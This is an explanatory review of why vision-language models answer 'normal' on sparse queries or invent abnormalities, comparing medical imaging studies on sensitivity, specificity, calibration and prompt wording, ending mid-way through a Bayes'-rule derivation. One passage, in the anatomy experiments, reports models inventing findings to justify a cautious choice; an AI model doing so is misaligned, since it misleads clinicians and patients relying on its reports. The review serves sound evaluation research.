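# Why vision-language models often answer "normal" when a query says little

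## Sparse queries, base rates and the measures used to study them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers have tested VLMs on chest X-rays, surveillance video and photographs of factory parts, where the most important answer is usually that something is wrong. Some of the models rarely give that answer, and report in fluent, confident prose that an image with a visible abnormality is normal. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five open models 864 yes-or-no questions about pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall and can kill within hours. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, but HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" every time.

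A user could send a VLM the same X-ray, which shows a small pneumothorax on the left side, with any of three requests. The first is "Describe this image." The second is "Is there a pneumothorax?" The third asks the same question after stating that the patient is 22 and has had sharp chest pain on the left since this morning. The image and the correct answer are the same for all three.

### What a query can leave out

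"Describe this image" is a *sparse query*, meaning that it leaves out information relevant to the answer. A paragraph about the ribs, the heart and the patient's posture would satisfy it. Queries can be more or less sparse. "Is there a pneumothorax?" adds a *named target* (a specific abnormality that the query mentions) and limits the answer to yes or no. The version with the history adds clinical context, but it still lacks a reference image, such as the same patient's X-ray from last year, and doesn't give the model permission to say "I cannot tell".

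Missing information affects human readers too. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews 20 studies of how radiologists use the information on a request form. In one, on abdominal X-rays of children, radiologists reported the position of a feeding tube in 95% of cases when the request asked for it. When the request did not ask, they mentioned the tube in 31% of cases (only four reports, so the figure is rough). Clinical history also generally improved accuracy, though five readers in a 1990 study of 247 chest X-rays did no better with it.

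History is less reliably helpful to a VLM. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that even irrelevant history swayed the models' decisions on chest X-rays. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, started with X-rays that a model had read correctly and added misleading text, such as a false earlier report. Across ten VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the answer then became wrong in 46% to 78% of cases on average, depending on the kind of text. Naming a target in the query carries a similar but milder risk, because a model can answer from the name alone. In Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues' *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a medical model given only the question text scored 55.3%, which was higher than the scores of two systems that were also given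 the X-ray.

Answer options limit what a model can say. Lee and colleagues gave their models twelve labels to choose from and counted anything else as wrong, which left no room for *abstention*, meaning declining to answer or asking for more information when the input does not settle the question. Models seldom abstain unprompted. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, asked eleven VLMs questions about everyday photographs that did not contain the answer. The eight open-source models abstained on 11% of these questions and the three closed ones on 16%. When asked instead whether the questions could be answered, the open-source models flagged 78% as unanswerable and the closed ones 95%, but they also wrongly rejected 23% and 32% of the questions that the photograph did settle. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma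 seldom chose an explicit "none of the above" option, even when the mammogram was blank, missing or an unrelated photograph.

A long query can still be sparse if it doesn't specify what to look for. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to flag anomalies in short surveillance clips. One of their prompts, about 120 words long, defined an anomaly as behaviour that is unexpected, unsafe or out of the ordinary, and included an instruction to analyse the clip rigorously. With that prompt, the model flagged 1.4% of the anomalous three-second clips in ShanghaiTech, a public benchmark. When the researchers added the benchmark's own list of anomalies, such as fighting, the figure rose to 43%. A 24-word prompt with the same list also reached 43%.

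Questions from ordinary users vary just as widely in length. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, ranging from 6 to 2,030 characters. Rewriting them to state the missing information raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. These were requests for everyday help, so the gain may differ when the task is to spot an abnormality.

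### How a VLM arrives at an answer

MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google released in 2025, follows the usual design. As Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes it, the 4B version joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder receives the X-ray at 896 by 896 pixels. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the next steps for Gemma 3 4B, the general model on which Google built MedGemma 4B: the encoder divides the image into 4,096 small patches, computes a string of numbers for each, and pools the result into 256 "image tokens". These enter the language model together with the tokens of the prompt, which are words or pieces of words. (A few newer models do without the encoder. Gemma 4 12B, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), takes the patches directly.)

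The language model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does not guarantee that the image will affect the answer much. Training has already made some continuations more likely than others, and the probability the model gives an answer before the image evidence is counted is its *prior*. How far the image should move that probability depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the image evidence is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent.

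A reader sees only the words a model selects, not their probabilities. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) gives the example of two images for which a model puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.56 and 0.94 and answers "Yes" to both. Likewise, 0.06 and 0.44 both produce "No", though 0.44 is close to even. The *decision threshold* is the score above which the output becomes "abnormal", and it is 0.5 when a model gives the more likely of two answers. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, the average probability Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "Yes" on X-rays that showed a pneumothorax was 0.026, far below this threshold.

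Kale and Bajwa told the models to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an explanation about fully inflated lungs continues from the "No" and cannot have led to it. An answer to "Describe this image" has no single token that decides it. The model may not say that the lungs are clear until its fifth sentence, or may never mention them, so researchers must decide how to score a finding that the model leaves out. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, searched each free-text answer for the names of findings, allowed for phrases such as "no evidence of", and counted an abnormality that the model had not mentioned as an omission.

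### Default-normal answers and what they resemble

A *default-normal answer* is a "normal", "no finding" or "no" that the model gives largely regardless of what the image shows. A single answer isn't enough to identify a default, since a correct "normal" may use exactly the same words, but changing the image shows the difference. Kale and Bajwa swapped each X-ray for another patient's with the opposite label. Unlike an answer that depends on the image, a default should not flip after this swap.

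A refusal is easier for a person to recognise. "I cannot interpret medical images" makes no claim about the image, and the user knows to look elsewhere. A scoring program that only searches for "yes" would count this reply as a "no", so a careful study counts refusals separately. HuatuoGPT and Qwen neither refused nor hedged in their answers about pneumothorax.

Poor vision is harder to rule out. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceptual failures from process failures. In a perceptual failure, the evidence the model extracts from the image lacks the detail needed to answer the question. In a process failure, the model extracts that detail but doesn't use it in its answer. Their example is the question "What color is the car?" about a street with several cars. Five VLMs, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a single answer to ambiguous questions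 like this 96% to 100% of the time. When told to list the candidates before answering, they often listed several cars but still named one colour.

If poor vision were the only problem, a model should detect large pneumothoraces more often than small ones. MedGemma-4B did. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, it found 40% of the smallest third and 55% of the largest third. HuatuoGPT and Qwen found none of any size. Kale and Bajwa also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without at better than chance, even in the two models that never answered "yes". The internal signal was weaker in those two than in the models that did detect the condition, so they probably have both a default answer and poor vision.

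A model can also default to a disease rather than "normal". *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers masked the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a direct diagnosis. The model did not abstain in 88% of cases, and its usual answer was basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The *base rate*, or prevalence, of a condition is how often it occurs in a population or dataset. The base rate can make a useless model look good. Suppose three models each read the same 100 X-rays, of which 10 are abnormal, a base rate of 10%.

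| Model | Abnormal cases flagged (of 10) | Normal cases called normal (of 90) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Always "abnormal" | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Uses the image, with errors | 8 | 72 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of abnormal cases that the model flags. *Specificity* is the share of normal cases that it calls normal. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two, and random guessing on a yes-or-no task scores 0.5. Plain accuracy ranks the model that never finds an abnormality above the one that finds eight in ten, and balanced accuracy corrects that order.

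Balanced accuracy also exposes false improvements. Lowering the decision threshold raises sensitivity but usually reduces specificity. When Kale and Bajwa forced HuatuoGPT to answer in one word, its sensitivity to lung nodules rose from almost zero to 79%, but its false-alarm rate rose by about as much, so balanced accuracy hardly changed. The model answered "yes" more often but was hardly better at distinguishing images with nodules from those without.

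*Calibration* is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of every 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

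ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfect ECE score is zero. The weight n_b / N keeps groups with few answers from dominating the result, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives as a reason to use ECE instead of an unweighted sum.

ECE alone does not detect a default to one answer. If the always-"normal" model in the table gave every answer a confidence of 90%, its ECE would be zero, but it would still miss all ten abnormal cases. ECE also depends on the base rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 97.6% confident on average in its answers about pneumothorax but right only half the time, which gives an ECE of 0.476. A model that answered "no" with the same confidence to every X-ray in the table would have an ECE of only 0.076. Studies also measure confidence differently. Kale and Bajwa computed it from the probabilities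 of the first answer token, while Wang and Li asked the models to state a percentage, and the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

The mix of cases in real test sets can make plain accuracy misleading, whether a model leans toward "normal" or toward "yes". *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 25 normal and 25 abnormal X-rays from a private collection. With a detailed prompt, MedGemma-27B gave exactly the right labels for all 25 normal X-rays and none of the abnormal ones, so its exact-label accuracy was 50%. It named at least one correct finding in 8% of the abnormal cases. CheXagent, another medical VLM, did so in 92%, but its exact-label accuracy was only 36%. In Wang and Li's set of targeted questions, 79% had the answer "yes". Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates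 on that set, about 21%, but both defaulted to "yes" and their balanced accuracy was close to chance.

Studies therefore disagree about whether VLMs tend to miss findings or report ones that aren't there, and a single model can do both. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, MedGemma-4B missed 62% of the pneumothoraces and wrongly reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on 68% of the X-rays without it. Studies should ask when a model defaults to normal, and for which findings.

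## Accuracy studies: which models miss abnormalities and which invent them

The most direct way to learn whether a model tends to miss abnormalities or invent them is to test it on images labelled by experts and count both kinds of error. Researchers have done this many times since 2025, mostly with medical images. In some studies the models classified almost every image as normal, while in others the models, sometimes the same ones, reported disease in nearly every healthy patient.

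### Missed abnormalities

Lung nodules are small, roughly round spots that can be an early sign of cancer, and human readers often overlook them too. *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, an August 2026 report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers a study in which Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University gave six VLMs 247 chest X-rays from a Japanese database. Of these, 154 showed a single CT-confirmed nodule, with a mean size of 17 mm, and 93 showed none. Five of the models received a generic prompt that requested a "concise report" and did not mention nodules. The sixth, CheXpert Plus, received no text. Two radiologists then read each answer and decided whether it described a nodule.

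All the models missed most of the nodules. The CheXpert Plus model found one out of 154. MedGemma-4B found 5.2% of them, GPT-4o-mini 6.5%, Qwen3-VL-8B 7.8%, and RadVLM, a model built for chest X-rays, 11%. RadVLM and MedGemma never reported a nodule that wasn't there. LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, 27.3%, but it also reported nodules on 27 of the 93 X-rays without one (29%). It reported nodules more often than the other models did, but was no more likely to report one when a nodule was present.

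Some of these misses may just be omissions, where the model wrote about other things instead. The study's preprint, *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, adds that the models found obvious nodules more often than subtle ones, so poor vision probably explains some of the misses too.

Models can miss an abnormality even when the prompt names it and requires an answer about it. For *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), radiologists in İzmir sent 10,675 chest X-rays to GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in October and November 2025. Their prompt told the model to "carefully analyze this CXR for pneumothorax" and to return only 1 if the condition was "present or strongly suspected" or 0 if it was absent. A pneumothorax was present on 22.3% of the X-rays. All three models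 had a specificity above 0.90, but their sensitivity ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 across three size groups.

Gemini 2 had the best accuracy, 0.79, but a model that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have scored 0.78. Gemini's accuracy and its specificity of 0.95 imply that it found between a fifth and just over a quarter of the pneumothoraces. Large pneumothoraces were easier to detect, but even the best model missed nearly two thirds of them. Sensitivity ranged from 0.19 to 0.36 for large pneumothoraces, defined as those covering more than about 3% of the image, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for small ones.

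Results have varied across tests of this finding. The İzmir paper cites an earlier evaluation by Ostrovsky in which ChatGPT reached a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.89 on a pneumothorax subgroup of 200 patients. The gap between 0.77 and figures around 0.2 is too large to treat any one of these numbers as a fixed property of VLMs.

Six fingers are easier to see than a small nodule or a thin rim of air. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) paired 100 medical images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, two kidneys fused into one or a heart that points to the right, with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked the model the same question about both kinds of image, such as how many fingers the hand has. The neutral prompt read "Answer the following question based on the attached medical image", followed by the question.

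The 25 VLMs tested averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the atypical ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the atypical images, with 43.9%, and got 79.9% on the typical ones. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 84.9% on the typical images and 43.0% on the atypical ones, so the extra reasoning helped only with ordinary anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience averaged 91.2% on the typical images and 83.0% on the atypical ones.

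The benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, also measures a *bias rate*, the share of atypical images on which a model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. A low score alone does not show that a model is falling back on what is usual. If a hand has six fingers, the answer "five" counts toward the bias rate, but other wrong answers, such as "seven", do not. GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of the atypical images and had a bias rate of 49.1%, so about seven in eight of its errors were the typical answer. Across all the models, 74% of answers for hands with extra fingers were "five", and 96% of answers for fused kidneys were "two".

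A model can have a low bias rate and still be inaccurate. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, had the lowest bias rate of the 25 models, at 36.0%, but also the lowest accuracy on atypical images, at 11.1%. Most of its wrong answers matched neither typical nor atypical anatomy. Its bias rate was lower than GPT-5's only because its errors were more varied.

Accuracy on atypical images barely rose with model size, from 25.0% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model (2 billion parameters) to 25.9% for the largest (235 billion). When Mayer and colleagues let the models answer "Unsure", the models did so on 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones.

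Answering "five" is not quite the same as answering "no finding", and an extra finger is a variant that is often harmless. But the benchmark adds a set of errors that poor visual perception does not explain well, since students could see what the models did not report.

Models can also lean toward rejecting a diagnosis when no image is involved. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on text-only intensive care records, with up to 448 measurements from a patient's first 24 hours, such as vital signs and blood results. The models had to decide whether the record supported a particular diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted the diagnosis for 50% of the patients who had it and rejected it for 85% of those who did not. The corresponding figures were 36% and 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 23% and 69% for Mistral-7B. All 13 models were more often correct for patients without the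 diagnosis than for patients with it.

Yu and colleagues call this a "healthy bias", though the "healthy" patients were also in intensive care and merely lacked the diagnosis in question. The test used tables of blood values, so it shows that a model can favour "no disease" without seeing an image, but not what happens when a VLM is given an X-ray. Part of the bias came from the decision threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 0.5 to the point where the two error rates were equal, between 0.43 and 0.48, GPT-4o accepted 65% of the true diagnoses, up from 52%.

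### Invented abnormalities

GPT-4o made the opposite error on brain scans. Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, tested it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 MRI examinations of cancer patients. Half showed a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Both models reported a lesion in all 50 of these, but GPT-4o also reported one in 46 of the 50 examinations without a metastasis, and Claude in 48.

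Some of the detections behind the perfect sensitivity were probably correct by accident. GPT-4o placed the lesion on the correct side of the brain in 62% of the positive cases and Claude in 76%. A model that reported a lesion every time and picked the side at random would get the side right in about half of them.

Nelles and colleagues think their prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. They told the models to imagine that they were radiologists, write a report and take the medical history into account. They also included the instruction "Indicate whether any pathological findings are visible" and asked for the size, region and side of any lesion. Every patient had a type of cancer that often spreads to the brain, and the researchers think the models may have given this history more weight than the image. A radiologist would take the history seriously too, but both groups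 of patients had it, so it could raise suspicion without helping anyone tell the groups apart.

In a dental study, false alarms also followed a prompt full of questions about lesions. Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, gave ChatGPT-5 256 X-rays of tooth roots. Three specialists had judged 128 of them normal and 128 abnormal, with signs of disease around the tip of the root. ChatGPT-5 called 112 of the abnormal X-rays abnormal, a sensitivity of 87.5%. It also called 112 of the normal ones abnormal, a specificity of 12.5%. Because it flagged the same share of each group, its answers gave no information about whether a tooth was diseased.

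ChatGPT-5 was prompted to "identify any radiographic abnormalities" and then fill in a list of ten features. The first item included "normal" as a choice, but later items on the lesion's borders (ill-defined, or well-defined with or without a rim of dense bone) and shape (irregular, round or oval) had no option for an X-ray with no lesion. Completing every item therefore meant describing a lesion, which could lead a model to report one in the first item.

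Different models can make opposite errors on the same prompt. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, tested three models in August and September 2025 on wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, 500 with a fracture and 500 without. All three received the same prompt, which described a research setting and asked for a yes-or-no fracture label, up to three boxes marking the location and a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o flagged most of the children without fractures, with a sensitivity of 0.854 and a specificity of 0.144. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (sensitivity 0.290, specificity 0.700) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.402 and 0.690) missed most of the fractures.

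The images contained enough information to detect most of the fractures, since a conventional neural network that the researchers trained on other wrist X-rays from the same hospital reached a sensitivity of 0.748 and a specificity of 0.894. GPT-4o's boxes barely overlapped with the true fractures (an average of 0.072, where 1 is a perfect match), so even when it correctly answered "yes", it had seldom located the fracture.

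The scoring rule made GPT-4o look more prone to reporting fractures than it was on single images. Nearly every child had two or more X-rays, and Haupt and colleagues counted a child as positive if the model flagged any of them. A model that flags 60% of single images at random would flag 84% of children with two images each, because the chance that it flags neither is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Claude and Gemini still missed most of the fractures under the same rule.

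Chest X-rays provide the clearest cases of missed disease and some of the clearest cases of invented findings. For their *HalluCXR* benchmark, Wang and Li tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. They counted 153 of these as normal because the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed findings. Each model received three requests per image. One was "Describe all findings visible in this chest X-ray image", with an instruction to be specific about locations and severity. Another asked whether there was evidence of one named finding, and the last was "Provide a differential diagnosis based on this image."

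On the normal X-rays, five of the six models often reported findings that the labels ruled out. Qwen2-VL did so in 43% of its answers, GPT-5.1 in 54%, LLaVA-NeXT in 69%, InternVL2 in 71% and Gemini 3 Flash in 89%. The sixth model, BiomedCLIP, did so in 7.6%. It doesn't write text and only matches an image against a fixed list of findings.

These percentages pool the three requests, and the last one makes an error almost unavoidable when the X-ray is normal. A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain a picture, and a normal X-ray has nothing to explain. Wang and Li acknowledge that this request may have encouraged speculation. On the yes-or-no questions alone, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT leaned toward "yes", while Qwen2-VL defaulted to "no", with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%. GPT-5.1 had the best balanced accuracy, 0.742. Qwen2-VL therefore missed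 most of the findings it was asked about by name, but still invented findings in a large share of its answers about normal X-rays.

The models most often invented common findings: lung opacity (a hazy or white area), fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. They most often left out rare ones. Across all the models, the omission rate was 75% for fractures and 71% for pneumothorax, although the set had only 18 X-rays with fractures and 21 with pneumothorax. Wang and Li think the models have learned how often each finding appears in reports. If so, a bias toward common findings would cause both kinds of error, sometimes in the same report. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), a November study of clinical photographs, can score one answer as both a false positive and a false negative.

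*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on a simpler task than detecting disease. The models saw grids of four or nine medical images and had to say which image did not belong, for instance because it was upside down or showed a different part of the body. In 705 of the 1,880 tasks, every image belonged. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 68.9% of the grids with an odd image and 2.9% of the grids without one. GPT-4o scored 68.0% and 22.7%. Khan and colleagues call this an "always-find-something" bias. A human expert scored 89.4% and 95.7%.

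MedGemma 1.5 4B showed the opposite tendency, with 44.6% and 64.1%. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the answer. It scored 86.1% when it stated the position of the odd image in its own words and 23.6% when it picked from a list of options. An upside-down X-ray is not a lesion, so these results bear only indirectly on missed diagnoses. They are good evidence that asking a model to find a fault can lead it to report one that isn't there.

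### The results side by side

The table gives the shares of abnormal cases and of normal cases that each model got right. In most rows these are sensitivity and specificity. In the anatomy and grid rows the model had to give a number, a side or a position, so chance accuracy there is not 50%.

| Source and date | Model | Request | Cases (abnormal / normal) | Abnormal right | Normal right | Main error |
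|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishio's study in AuntMinnie, Aug 2026 | Six VLMs | "Concise report", nodules not mentioned | 154 / 93 | 0.6–27.3% | 71–100% | Misses |
| *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection*, run Oct–Nov 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Pneumothorax: 1 or 0 | 2,379 / 8,296 | 16–36%, by size | Over 90% | Misses |
| Mayer and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Plain question, such as the number of fingers | 100 / 100 | 43.9% | 79.9% | Typical answer |
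| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, text only | Does the record support this diagnosis? | Intensive care records, 200 diagnoses | 50.0% | 85.0% | Misses |
| Wang and Li, 2026 | Qwen2-VL | Is there evidence of a named finding? | 79% / 21% of 856 questions | 20.8% | 88.8% | Misses |
| Wang and Li, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three requests | 153 normal X-rays | Not applicable | 10.9% | False alarms |
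| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Find the odd image | 1,175 / 705 | 68.9% | 2.9% | False alarms |
| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Find the odd image | 1,175 / 705 | 44.6% | 64.1% | Misses |
| Haupt and colleagues, run Aug–Sept 2025 | GPT-4o | Fracture label, boxes and confidence | 500 / 500 | 85.4% | 14.4% | False alarms |
| Haupt and colleagues, run Aug–Sept 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fracture label, boxes and confidence | 500 / 500 | 29.0% | 70.0% | Misses |
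| Haupt and colleagues, run Aug–Sept 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fracture label, boxes and confidence | 500 / 500 | 40.2% | 69.0% | Misses |
| Hassanein and colleagues, Feb 2026 | ChatGPT-5 | List of ten features, several about a lesion | 128 / 128 | 87.5% | 12.5% | False alarms |
| Nelles and colleagues, Mar 2026 | GPT-4o | Report with cancer history and lesion size | 50 / 50 | 100% | 8% | False alarms |
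| Nelles and colleagues, Mar 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Report with cancer history and lesion size | 50 / 50 | 100% | 4% | False alarms |

Most of these models could barely tell abnormal images from normal ones, so their results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the same wrists, though one flagged nearly everybody and the other flagged few. Balanced accuracy was also 0.50 for ChatGPT-5 on teeth, 0.54 and 0.52 for the two models on brain scans, and between 0.48 and 0.56 for the six models on nodules. When the image hardly affects the answer, something else must determine whether a model says "yes" or "no", and therefore whether its errors are mostly false alarms or missed abnormalities.

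### What might set the direction

Subtle lesions account for some of the misses, as the nodule and pneumothorax results suggest, but not all of them. Displaced fractures, in which the pieces of bone have moved apart, are easy to see on a wrist X-ray, and the trained network of Haupt and colleagues caught 96% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 24%, slightly below its rate for all fractures. GPT-4o caught about 85% of fractures whatever their type, as one would expect of a model that flags 85% of all images. In the anatomy benchmark, GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions. Subtlety also doesn't explain why a model would report a fracture in a healthy wrist. It may make the image evidence weak, but weak evidence could lead a model either to miss an abnormality or to invent one.

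The share of abnormal cases in a test set is unlikely to explain why some models miss abnormalities and others invent them. A model processes each case separately, with no information about how many of the others are abnormal, so the mix changes its accuracy but not its tendency to answer "normal" or "abnormal". Among the X-ray and MRI tests of a single condition, the nodule set had the largest share of abnormal cases, 62%, and the models tested on it missed nearly all of them. The researchers' choice of patients and images, however, can make one kind of error easier to make than the other. Children's wrists contain open growth plates, gaps in the bone that look rather like fractures, and the models sometimes drew their boxes there. Nelles and colleagues picked the slice in which a metastasis was largest, and a random slice for patients without one.

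Whether the prompt names the abnormality doesn't separate the studies where models miss findings from those where they invent them either. Three models that received the word "pneumothorax" missed most cases. Of three that had to look for a fracture, two erred in one direction and one in the other. The nodule prompt named no abnormality, and the models missed the nodules. Wang and Li's request to describe all findings also named none, but it produced many invented findings. Wang and Li found that their yes-or-no question cut the share of faulty answers by between 18 and 75 percentage points compared with the open request. Much of that drop occurs because a free report can be wrong about any of twelve findings, while a yes-or-no answer can be wrong about only one.

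The rest of the wording looks more promising. Models raised false alarms when the request assumed there was something to find, such as a lesion's size, borders or shape, the odd image in a grid, or a differential diagnosis. They missed abnormalities when asked for a concise report or a single digit, requests that make no such assumption. The wording also depended on the researchers' preferences and effort. Nelles and colleagues refined their prompt through ten rounds on five other patients. The nodule researchers did no prompt optimisation, according to *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*, a notice from DQBM at the University of Zurich.

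This pattern has exceptions, and anyone who looks for a pattern in nine finished studies will find one. The wrist prompt implied that there was a fracture by asking for boxes around it, but only GPT-4o's answers followed that suggestion. MedGemma 1.5 received the same grids as Qwen3-VL-8B but tended toward the opposite answer.

So the model matters too, as it did in Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax audit. But no model family errs in the same direction from one study to the next. GPT-4o flagged 86% of the healthy wrists in August and September 2025, but missed most pneumothoraces in October and November. Both teams used OpenAI's API with the temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 71% of the fractures but reported a lesion in 98 of 100 brain examinations. Qwen3-VL-8B found 8% of the nodules but reported an odd image in nearly every grid that had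 none.

Comparing separate studies cannot isolate the cause of these reversals. The wrist and pneumothorax studies differed in body part, patient age, the wording of the request, the form of the answer and the rule for combining several images. Any or all of these differences could have caused GPT-4o's reversal. Finding out which requires a test that keeps the images and the model fixed and changes only the request.

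### The same images with a different request

Mayer and colleagues ran three such comparisons on their anatomy images. In one, they replaced the specific question with a general one, "Can you see anything atypical in the attached medical image?" The lean towards "typical" disappeared, and most of the ten models called most of the typical images atypical. On the atypical images, GPT-5 answered "yes" 93 times out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 times and Llama 4 Maverick every time.

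When Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called an image atypical, its explanation named the actual variant 34% of the time, and no other model did better, so the correct answers did not reflect better vision. A model could count five fingers on a six-fingered hand and still agree that the image was atypical for some other reason. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers chose the typical images for the anatomy in question, and a few may have contained an unrelated abnormality.

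In the second comparison, the researchers told the model that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, supplied the matching answer, and instructed the model to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence. That answer was correct for the atypical images, so GPT-5's accuracy on them predictably rose from 44% to 95%. The typical images are the more informative test, because they contradicted the suggestion. GPT-5's accuracy on them fell from 80% to 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's fell less, from 67% to 57%.

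In the third comparison, the researchers asked the models to choose between two courses of action for the patient, such as a routine scan or a referral for genetic counselling. They did this for 70 of the images, and the right choice depended on the anatomy. GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of the atypical images and 22.9% of the typical ones, nearly the reverse of its results on the plain questions. The written reasoning of GPT-5 and the other models suggested that they were choosing the more cautious option and sometimes inventing findings to justify it. Mayer and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the set is small and the results depend heavily on how the options are phrased.

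In these experiments, warning that rare cases exist changed models' answers far less than asking a question that presumed an abnormality or supplying the answer in the prompt. A warning about "rare cases or non-standard anatomy" raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 for GLM-4.5V. Two worked examples, one typical and one atypical, did not close the gap either.

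The comparisons do not show where in the model the request takes effect. Mayer and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a box around each finger, kidney or other structure being counted, and used the number of boxes as its count. The count was correct for 84% of the typical images and 10% of the atypical ones. The bias towards typical anatomy was therefore present even when the model only had to mark structures in the image, so it is hard to attribute the whole error to the wording of the final answer.

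### Newer models

None of the nine studies in the table tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest general-purpose models they tested are from the same generation as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and several studies tested the much older GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna Decisions at 0.95 on pneumonia in children and 0.73 on chest X-ray findings. The three other systems in the comparison scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on the chest X-rays. Each task has only one score, and a model that missed a quarter of the findings could score near 0.73, as could one that invented as many. The score therefore doesn't show whether the GPT-6 model tends to miss findings or invent them.

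## Theory: how a base rate decides the answer when image evidence is weak

Most of the models in the accuracy studies barely distinguished abnormal images from normal ones, yet many of them gave one answer much more often than the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can account for both facts. It also explains how changing the request can reverse the answer for the same image.

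### Adding the prior to the evidence

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an abnormality are the probability that the image is abnormal divided by the probability that it is normal, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Write A for abnormal, N for normal and E for the evidence that a model extracts from the image. Bayes' rule gives one expression for each possibility:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

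P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(E):

P(A | E) / P(N | E) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | N)]

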